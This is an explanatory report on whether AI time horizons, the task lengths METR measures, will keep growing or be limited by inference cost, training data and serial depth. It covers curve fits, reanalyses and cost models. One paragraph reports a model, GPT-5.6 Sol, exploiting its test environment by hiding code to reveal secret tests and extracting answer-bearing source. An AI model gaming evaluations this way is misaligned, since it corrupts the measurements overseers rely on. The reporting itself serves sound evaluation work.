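# Limits to the growth of AI task length: inference cost, training data and serial depth

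## How AI task length is measured and what saturation would mean

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the working time a skilled person would need to complete it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. On METR's software tasks, the best system of 2019 had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and the best of February 2026 had one of about twelve hours. Growth between those dates was roughly exponential. Many forecasts of what AI will soon do extrapolate this trend, but the cost of running AI, the supply of text to train it on and the structure of long tasks could each slow this growth.

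The AI systems in this report are language models, which read and write text in tokens that are, on average, somewhat shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first training stage, a model learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human-written text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to a score, such as whether its code passed tests. Inference means running the trained model, and each run costs money. Recent models mostly write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps form the chain of thought, and later steps can use the results of earlier ones. For long tasks, developers add software that gives the model tools, such as a command line, and returns the results to it. The model and this software together are called an agent.

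### From timed people to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it. Its 170 tasks comprise 66 single actions of one to 30 seconds, 97 mostly software tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. For example, picking the shell script out of four file names takes three seconds, working out a data-conversion rule from examples and writing the script for it takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a trading simulator to run 30 times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers had to estimate.

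AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance. Success rates fall as human time rises, and the last step is to fit a curve to that fall:

p = σ( β · (ln h − ln t) ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The values of h and β are chosen to best match the agent's record. When t equals h, ln h − ln t is zero and σ(0) is one half, so p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which β · (ln h − ln t) equals ln 4, or about 1.39.

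For example, METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio of the two is 10.7, which has a natural logarithm of 2.37. β is therefore 1.39 / 2.37, or about 0.585. With h = 289 minutes and this value of β, the formula gives a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour task and 22% on a forty-hour task.

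That curve is flat, with an 80% horizon nearly eleven times shorter than the 50% horizon, compared with four to six times shorter in the 2025 paper. A flat curve makes the 50% horizon sensitive to small changes in success rate. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 55% of tasks around the five-hour mark instead of 50%, with the same β, its horizon would have been about 6 hours 47 minutes, which is 40% longer.

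### What a time horizon does not measure

The hours in a twelve-hour horizon measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new estimates, agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A 50% horizon also partly reflects which tasks a model can do at all. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

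The time horizon doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI can do. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have complete instructions and results that software can check. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The human times are also those of people new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few of METR's internal coding jobs, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

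AI task horizons appear shorter in records of real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' estimated success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take humans two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A curve through the October figures would cross 50% at roughly two hours, well short of what the same generation of models reaches on METR's suite. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a harsher comparison at 80% success. It puts the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google, and calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Those estimates are themselves extrapolated from a general capability index, and the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward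 adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The exact multiples therefore deserve little weight, but it is hard to dispute that horizons on real tasks are shorter. The newcomer effect explains part of the gap, but even the top of its 5-to-18 range is below 33.

METR also does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A long horizon therefore refers to connected work of this kind, which is also what the debate about steps that must come in order concerns.

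### The measurements from 2025 to November 2026

The doubling time is the time it takes for the longest measured horizon to double. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days over 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, so the horizon grew about 3.4-fold a year. It rose from two seconds for OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

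In January 2026 METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, using the old estimates for the earliest models. Growth was much faster from later starting points, with a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon grows about 17-fold in a year.

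Some of that speed came from the change of tasks. The old suite had given a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024, on a mostly overlapping set of models. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers the new suite better but acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

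Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a task length of about twelve hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The next large revision came on 20 November 2026, when METR published its evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the suite gained tasks estimated to take humans much longer. Faisal, relaying reporting by The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week and the doubling time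 at roughly 3.6 months, and adds that the models still fall short of people where work calls for judgment. These figures are third-hand, and the same article gives the doubling time of METR's original chart as four months, where the 2025 paper gives seven, so it may contain other errors. If 3.6 months is right, horizons grow tenfold a year. This doubling time is a little longer than January's 89 days, but the difference may come from the change in tasks, since the earlier revision moved the doubling time by 20 days on much the same models.

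### How reliable the longest estimates are

The estimates become less precise as task length increases. In the table, the figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 release, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee. The last column shows the upper end of the confidence interval divided by the estimate.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
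| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | 5.5 |

The cause is a shortage of tasks that the best models fail. To estimate the task length at which success drops to one half, the fit needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving too few failures on long tasks to constrain the curve. Data on human completion times is also limited. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 rely on estimates. Errors in those estimates change the task lengths used in the fit.

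Cheating is a newer problem. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught the model exploiting flaws in the test environment more often than any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests; in another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes lengthens the horizon and counting them as failures shortens it, and METR found that the result depended heavily on that choice. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.)

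The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. If a suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the trend barely changes. Kwa and colleagues therefore put more confidence in the trend than in the figure for any one model. This advantage holds only while the errors are similar across models, and it is weakest for the newest models, whose estimates depend on the few longest tasks. A slowdown would first appear in those same models.

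### A ceiling, slower growth and unaffordable growth

Even the enlarged suite was already nearly saturated by early 2026, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. The best models fail too few of its tasks for it to measure them. Saturation of AI task length itself would mean that growth slows towards a ceiling. A saturated test produces very wide confidence intervals, as with Claude Opus 4.6, but it is no evidence that the models have stopped improving.

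People who say that task length will "hit a limit" may mean any of three outcomes, which simple arithmetic can distinguish. If a horizon of twelve hours doubled every four months, it would reach one month of human work (167 hours) after about 15 months. After two years, or six doublings, it would reach 768 hours, about four and a half months of work.

With a ceiling, the horizon approaches a fixed value but never reaches it. If the ceiling is 40 hours, AI never completes month-long tasks at 50% success. Such growth is usually modelled with a logistic curve that plots the horizon against calendar time, while the logistic curve in METR's method plots success against task length. METR does not fit a levelling curve to its series, because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential and small changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling.

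If growth only slows, task length has no ceiling, but the doubling time lengthens and longer tasks arrive later. At seven months per doubling, the same twelve hours become about 129 hours after two years, and month-long tasks take 27 months to arrive instead of 15. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, forecasts that growth of about tenfold a year will give way to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computation. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than the total only while it is a small share of it.

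Growth can also continue at a price few will pay. The horizon could reach 768 hours on schedule, but with a run costing more than four and a half months of a skilled person's wages. The relevant quantity would then be the cost ratio, the AI's cost on a task divided by a person's, which METR's formula does not include. METR checks that an agent had enough tokens to work with, but it counts a success the same whether those tokens cost one dollar or ten thousand. Measured horizons could therefore keep growing while employers still hire people for the longest tasks.

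Inference cost would limit task length if the computation an agent needs rose faster with task length than human wages do, so that long tasks became possible well before they were worth buying. Training data would become the limit if developers used up the public human-written text that pretraining depends on and found no equally useful substitute. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The argument that it limits task length is that, on some long tasks, adding processors or running more copies of a model in parallel cannot shorten this chain.

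## What the growth curve shows so far

The horizons METR had published by November 2026 show no slowdown and, if anything, have grown faster since 2024 than before. This is weaker evidence against a ceiling than it seems, because growth towards a ceiling looks almost exactly like exponential growth until the ceiling is close.

### Exponential and logistic growth

Under exponential growth the horizon h rises in proportion to its current size, so dh/dt = k · h. The constant k sets the speed, and the doubling time is ln 2 / k. Logistic growth adds one factor:

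dh/dt = k · h · (1 − h/L)

Here L is the ceiling. The proportional growth rate is now k(1 − h/L) instead of k, and solving the equation gives an S-shaped curve, also called a sigmoid:

h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

While h is much smaller than L, the extra factor is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling the growth rate is still 0.9k, so the doubling time is only about 11% longer than at the start. A doubling time that began at four months would be 4.4 months at a tenth of the ceiling, 5.3 months at a quarter and eight months at half. METR's original estimate of the doubling time had a 95% confidence interval from 20% below the estimate to 16% above it, so an 11% increase would fall within that interval.

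The date t₀ is the inflection point, where h equals L/2. The number of hours added to the horizon each month rises until t₀ and falls afterwards. After that date, the horizon can never quite double again. A sigmoid fit is therefore easy to check, because its ceiling is twice the fitted horizon at t₀.

### The sigmoid fit of February 2026

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the 50% horizons of 15 leading models on METR's original task suite, released between February 2019 (GPT-2) and November 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max). The best-fitting curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Ge and colleagues consider both this curve and continued exponential growth plausible.

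Their inflection date, in early June 2025, implies a ceiling of no more than about four hours. METR put the horizon of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 110 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August, at 137 minutes. The curve's typical error is about five minutes, so it must have been below two hours in early June, before either release. The ceiling, L, is twice the curve's value at the inflection, so it is below four hours.

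Claude Opus 4.5 came out within days of the last model in the fit, and METR first estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite. That estimate was too uncertain to refute the ceiling by itself. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about twelve hours in February 2026, on the revised suite. The revision had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage puts it at about six hours, which is still within the very wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to reconcile with the ceiling. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts its 80% horizon at four hours, and 50% horizons have been at least four times as long as 80% horizons, which implies a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more. If Faisal's report of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra is right, the longest horizon is now several times the supposed ceiling.

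Ge and colleagues also built a two-part model, which is the more interesting half of the paper because it gives a reason for the curve to bend:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is a model's release date, b is its base ability, which comes mostly from pretraining, and r is the ability it gains from training to reason in a chain of thought. r is zero for models without such training. Both b and r follow sigmoids, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In this account, base ability grew exponentially until further scaling became too expensive, and growth came mainly from reasoning after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The fit puts the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026.

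The two abilities multiply, and Ge and colleagues prove that a product of sigmoids can look like a single exponential. If k sigmoids have evenly spaced inflection points, their product at first grows like e^(kt). Each time a sigmoid levels off, the growth rate drops by about 1/k of its original value, and after the last one the product is flat. A long record of exponential growth could therefore come from a series of technologies, each with its own limit, and the growth would end when no new one arrived.

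The two-part model gives nearly the same horizons as METR's seven-month doubling time until about July 2026, then levels off. Starting from GPT-5's 137 minutes, doubling every seven months gives roughly six hours by June 2026. Reasoning would then be at half its final value, so its remaining growth could at most double the horizon, to a ceiling of under 13 hours if base ability had already levelled off. Opus 4.6 came close to that ceiling four months before reasoning was predicted to start slowing, and the later estimates are above it. Measured horizons have exceeded both the two-part model and the seven-month exponential it was meant to challenge. The change of task suite explains some of the excess but not most of it.

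The single sigmoid matched the 2025 data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But the comparison favoured the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, missing GPT-2's two-second horizon by two minutes adds a squared error of 4, while missing GPT-5's horizon by a fifth adds about 750. A few models from 2025 therefore determined the shape of the curve, and the first five years of data hardly affected it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested their curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

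Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids the second problem. Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, fitted several candidate curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and, like Ge and colleagues, attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. Neither group settles how much further reasoning can go, but the horizons measured so far suggest that its limit lies later than the February paper estimated.

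### A statistical reanalysis of METR's data

METR's method treats equal multiples of human time as equal steps in difficulty, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 counts the same as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student from the same set of answers. In their main model:

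log-odds of success = α − β · θ, with θ = f(log t) + deviations

Here α is an AI system's ability, θ is a task's difficulty and t is its human time. The function f converts human time into expected difficulty, and the deviations allow a task, or a family of similar tasks, to be harder or easier than its length suggests. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allow f to be a curve, which is the same for every system.

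The analysis also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs of a task. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

The fitted f is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For AI systems, METR's half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult than its two-minute ones, so raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. On task families left out of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates were more accurate than those from a version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures. The new estimates differ most from METR's for six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4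 era, and some of the new estimates lie outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

The recent end of the chart barely changes, because METR's method and the new ones give nearly identical curves for the strongest systems. Growth is also still exponential, and Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they do not challenge this. Their ability scores α, which involve no conversion into minutes, match METR's horizons almost perfectly on a logarithmic scale after rescaling (R² = 0.996). Ability has therefore risen about as steadily as METR's chart suggests.

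The reanalysis implies that a bend in METR's chart would be ambiguous evidence about a ceiling until someone had checked the difficulty of the new, longer tasks. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and there is no reason to expect f to stay straight beyond that. If f becomes steep, measured horizons will grow more slowly even if models keep improving at the same rate. If f flattens again, horizons will jump without a matching gain in ability.

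### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Many forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point. The main reason, which Todd gives in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that an AI that has learned enough planning and error correction for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. Employers assume something similar when they hire someone for years after a week-long trial. In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, the claim is that f flattens at long durations, so each further doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in ability.

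Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes only 10% less time than the one before. Six doublings would then take under 19 months, compared with 24 at a constant four months each. Infinitely many doublings would take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon would be infinite by then.

A second argument for faster growth is weak. The argument is that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every kind of mental work, could do a task of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if superintelligence is coming, growth must at some stage be faster than exponential. But someone who accepts these premises could just as well conclude that present methods will not produce superintelligence. A superintelligent system might also have a horizon of thousands or millions of years, which exponential growth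 would eventually reach.

The argument from planning skills is better, but it relies on the fact that people who do well in a week-long work trial usually do well in the job, which may not be true of AI. AI systems already pass many tests like those employers use to select staff, but they still cannot do most of those jobs. The day-long tasks in METR's suite also look more like a work trial than a day of ordinary work. AI systems might therefore plan well enough for a real week of work only once their measured horizon was already several months. If growth then became faster than exponential, the change would come later than the benchmark suggested.

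The data so far give the argument little support. Growth sped up after 2024, but a one-time switch to a steeper exponential explains that equally well, and Epoch attributes the speedup to reasoning models, which fits such a switch. Nguyen and Fithian's f does not flatten between 30 minutes and the end of METR's range. The disagreement is about tasks that take weeks or months, which nobody has measured.

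### Success rates on the companies' own research

Naam compares benchmark horizons with real work in both level and growth. He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts implied. The claim about growth matters more to whether there is a ceiling, since even a hundredfold gap in level is, as Naam notes, only about seven doublings.

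His benchmark horizons need care because he estimates them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. He uses a rule of thumb that five points on the index double the 80% horizon. His multiples of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google imply benchmark horizons of roughly six to nine hours, but the longest 80% horizon he reports from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Dividing those four hours by OpenAI's 16 minutes gives a multiple of 15, though the true multiple is probably larger because OpenAI's October models are newer.

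According to Naam, Google DeepMind published its chart with the release of Gemini Argon. The chart covers only one period, so it cannot show slower growth.

The success rates that OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four and four to eight hours do cover two dates, March and October. METR's logistic formula turns them into rough horizons if each group of tasks stands for its middle length, 2.8 and 5.7 hours respectively:

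| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.00 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than METR's benchmark trend but faster than the seven-month doubling time in the 2025 paper. The 80% horizon barely changed. The calculation is crude because it uses only two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures are extrapolated far beyond the data. Still, it suggests that the slowdown Naam describes is mainly a problem of reliability. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones.

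The kind of work also affects how reliably agents complete short tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for systems that run and serve models. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments. When success depends this much on the kind of work, it falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so the 80% horizon is far shorter than the 50% horizon.

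Changes in what researchers delegate could also distort the trend. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were giving agents longer, higher-level tasks, and the Russian report relays the company's warning that the mix of tasks may have changed as models improved. If people hand over harder work as soon as agents can handle easier work, success rates understate the improvement. The rates could also overstate it, because an AI classifier judged success and left out sessions with unclear outcomes, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in roughly the first seven months of 2026 had needed at least one human intervention.

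OpenAI's figures therefore show a much lower level on real work but are only weak evidence of slower growth. The company's internal version of the Epoch index suggests faster growth. According to the Russian report, it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch's measurements. By Naam's rule of five points per doubling, these rates imply doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months.

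### METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and employees, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

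The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from the use of AI in research.

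Adding the latest unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Chan and Huamani report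 in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

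A doubled pace also fits poorly with the public horizon data. Horizons were already doubling roughly every three to four months in METR's comparison period. If they tracked Anthropic's index, they should now double every six to eight weeks, but Faisal reports 3.6 months for recent public models. Perhaps Anthropic's earlier growth was slower than the frontier's, or the newest gains are still in unreleased models. Either way, the report is evidence against a slowdown on checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence that the pace has doubled across the industry.

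METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This is the most direct statement about the supply of these inputs from anyone with inside access, but METR has little confidence in it. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

### Why curve fitting needs a mechanism

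The table compares three curves that start from an assumed present horizon of 40 hours, about a work week, now doubling every four months. The first is exponential, the second is logistic with a ceiling of 400 hours, and on the third each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

| Curve | A year ago | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling of 400 hours | 4.4 hours | 40 hours | 211 hours | 367 hours |
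| Exponential | 5.0 hours | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
| Faster than exponential | 7.1 hours | 40 hours | 418 hours | about 16,600 hours |

The three curves differ by a factor of 1.6 over the past year. The upper bound of METR's confidence interval for a single strong model is about twice the estimate at best and more than five times at worst, so all three curves would fit the past year acceptably. Two years ahead, they differ by a factor of 45. More data will rule out the logistic curve only after the horizon has passed the proposed ceiling, and someone can then propose a higher one. The horizon has already passed the four-hour ceiling proposed in February 2026, but that is not evidence against a ceiling of 400 hours.

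Ge and colleagues reach a similar view of their own model. Its forecast depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning arrives, and they leave that question to people who know the field. Estimating the height of a ceiling also takes knowledge from outside the model. Anyone arguing for 400 hours rather than 4,000 has to derive the number from something measurable while the horizon is still rising, such as the cost of a long run or the amount of text left to train on.

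## How the cost of a task grows with its length

The cost of completing a task is the cost of one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts needed to succeed. Doubling the length of a task roughly doubles the cost of an attempt, but it also roughly doubles the cost of paying a person to do the task. If AI becomes too expensive compared with a person on long tasks, the main reason must therefore be the number of attempts, which depends on how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer.

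### The half-life model

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance, per hour of task length, that an agent makes an error from which it does not recover. If that chance is the same in every hour, success falls exponentially with length:

p = 2^(−t/H)

Here H is the agent's 50% horizon, and p and t are the chance of success and the task's human time, as before. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) to explain METR's results. He called H the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would complete half of ten-hour tasks, a quarter of twenty-hour tasks and one in sixteen forty-hour tasks.

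Ord drew exponential curves over METR's success rates for six agents. Judged by eye, they fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others, although the exponential has one adjustable parameter and the logistic has two. If success rates fall exponentially with task length, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, and the difference is within measurement error.

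Newer models fit the half-life model less well. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 give a ratio of only 0.09 between the 80% and 50% horizons. Failures on very easy tasks seem to cause much of the discrepancy. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. This lowered the 50% horizon from twelve hours to nine and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. The resulting ratio is roughly a quarter, much closer to Ord's prediction. The half-life model may describe the decline on longer tasks fairly well but fail to account for occasional failures on very easy ones.

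Under a constant hazard, an agent's time horizon falls steeply as the required reliability rises. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a ten-hour half-life could do only nine-minute tasks at 99% reliability. Its 99% horizon would reach ten hours after six more doublings, which would take two years at four months each.

Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), a fuller version of the same essay, adds that the horizons at all success rates lengthen by the same factor if and only if the hazard falls by that factor at every stage of a task. This holds for any success curve. METR's 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025, which is consistent with such a uniform improvement. The 2026 figures for OpenAI's own research tasks are not, because the 50% horizon grew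 much faster than the 80% horizon.

### Errors that compound over many steps

A constant hazard is what one would expect if a task were a chain of steps and a single failed step ruined the whole. With an error rate of e per step and independent errors, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate q and solving for n gives:

n = ln q / ln(1 − e) ≈ −ln q / e

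An agent with an error rate of 1% per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, it has the same chance of completing a task of 693 steps. Accuracy per step has risen by only 0.9 percentage points, but the task is ten times as long. A benchmark of single steps could therefore seem nearly saturated while task length was still growing quickly.

The model's half-life in hours can be converted to an error rate per step. If an hour of human work corresponds to 100 steps by the agent, a half-life of ten hours means the agent has a 50% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a fatal error. It therefore makes one fatal error in about 1,440 steps on average. Doubling the half-life requires halving that error rate.

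Small gains in accuracy may still take a lot of computation. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that, under a widely used scaling law from 2022, halving the error rate through larger training runs alone would take roughly 90 times as much computation. According to the step formula, this would double task length. No developer increases its training computation ninetyfold every few months, so most of the measured growth in task length must have come from other sources, such as better training methods and reasoning.

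The steps of a real task are rarely independent. Ududec's *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* replaces the single error rate with a separate probability of success for each step, given that the agent did the earlier steps well enough. The chance of completing the task is the product of these probabilities. The hazard, or chance of failing at the next step, falls during the task if later steps are easier for an agent that has got that far, and rises if small mistakes pile up. Ududec's model accounted for a pattern of shared errors across AI systems that METR's curve had left unexplained, but a similar pattern across tasks remained.

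### The expected cost of one success

Suppose a buyer runs an agent on a task, checks the result at the end and starts again from the beginning if it is wrong. Each attempt costs c·t, where c is the cost of running the agent per human-hour of task. If attempts are independent, the expected number needed for one success is 1/p, or 2^(t/H). The expected cost is:

C = c · t · 2^(t/H)

A person costs w·t, where w is the hourly wage. The cost ratio is therefore (c/w) · 2^(t/H), and it reaches 1 at the break-even length:

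t* = H · log₂(w/c)

The table assumes that c is $10, the wage is $100 an hour and the half-life is ten hours. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual system.

| Task length | Success per attempt | Expected attempts | AI cost | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 71% | 1.4 | $71 | $500 | 0.14 |
| 10 hours | 50% | 2 | $200 | $1,000 | 0.2 |
| 20 hours | 25% | 4 | $800 | $2,000 | 0.4 |
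| 33 hours | 10% | 10 | $3,300 | $3,300 | 1 |
| 40 hours | 6% | 16 | $6,400 | $4,000 | 1.6 |
| 80 hours | 0.4% | 256 | $204,800 | $8,000 | 26 |
| 167 hours (a month) | 0.001% | 106,000 | $178 million | $16,700 | 10,600 |

The agent costs well under the break-even level on a 20-hour task and far over it on an 80-hour one. Cheaper computation raises the break-even length only slowly. Each halving of c adds one half-life, H, so the first halving raises the break-even length from 33 hours to 43. Doubling H raises it to 66 hours, and matching that through price alone would take a tenfold cut in c, from $10 to $1.

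The large sums in the table, such as $178 million for a month of work, are hypothetical because nobody would pay them. An attempt is worth buying only if its chance of success exceeds c/w, here 10%, and the chance falls to exactly that level at the break-even length. For longer tasks, a sensible buyer hires a person, so the wall marks the length at which AI use would stop.

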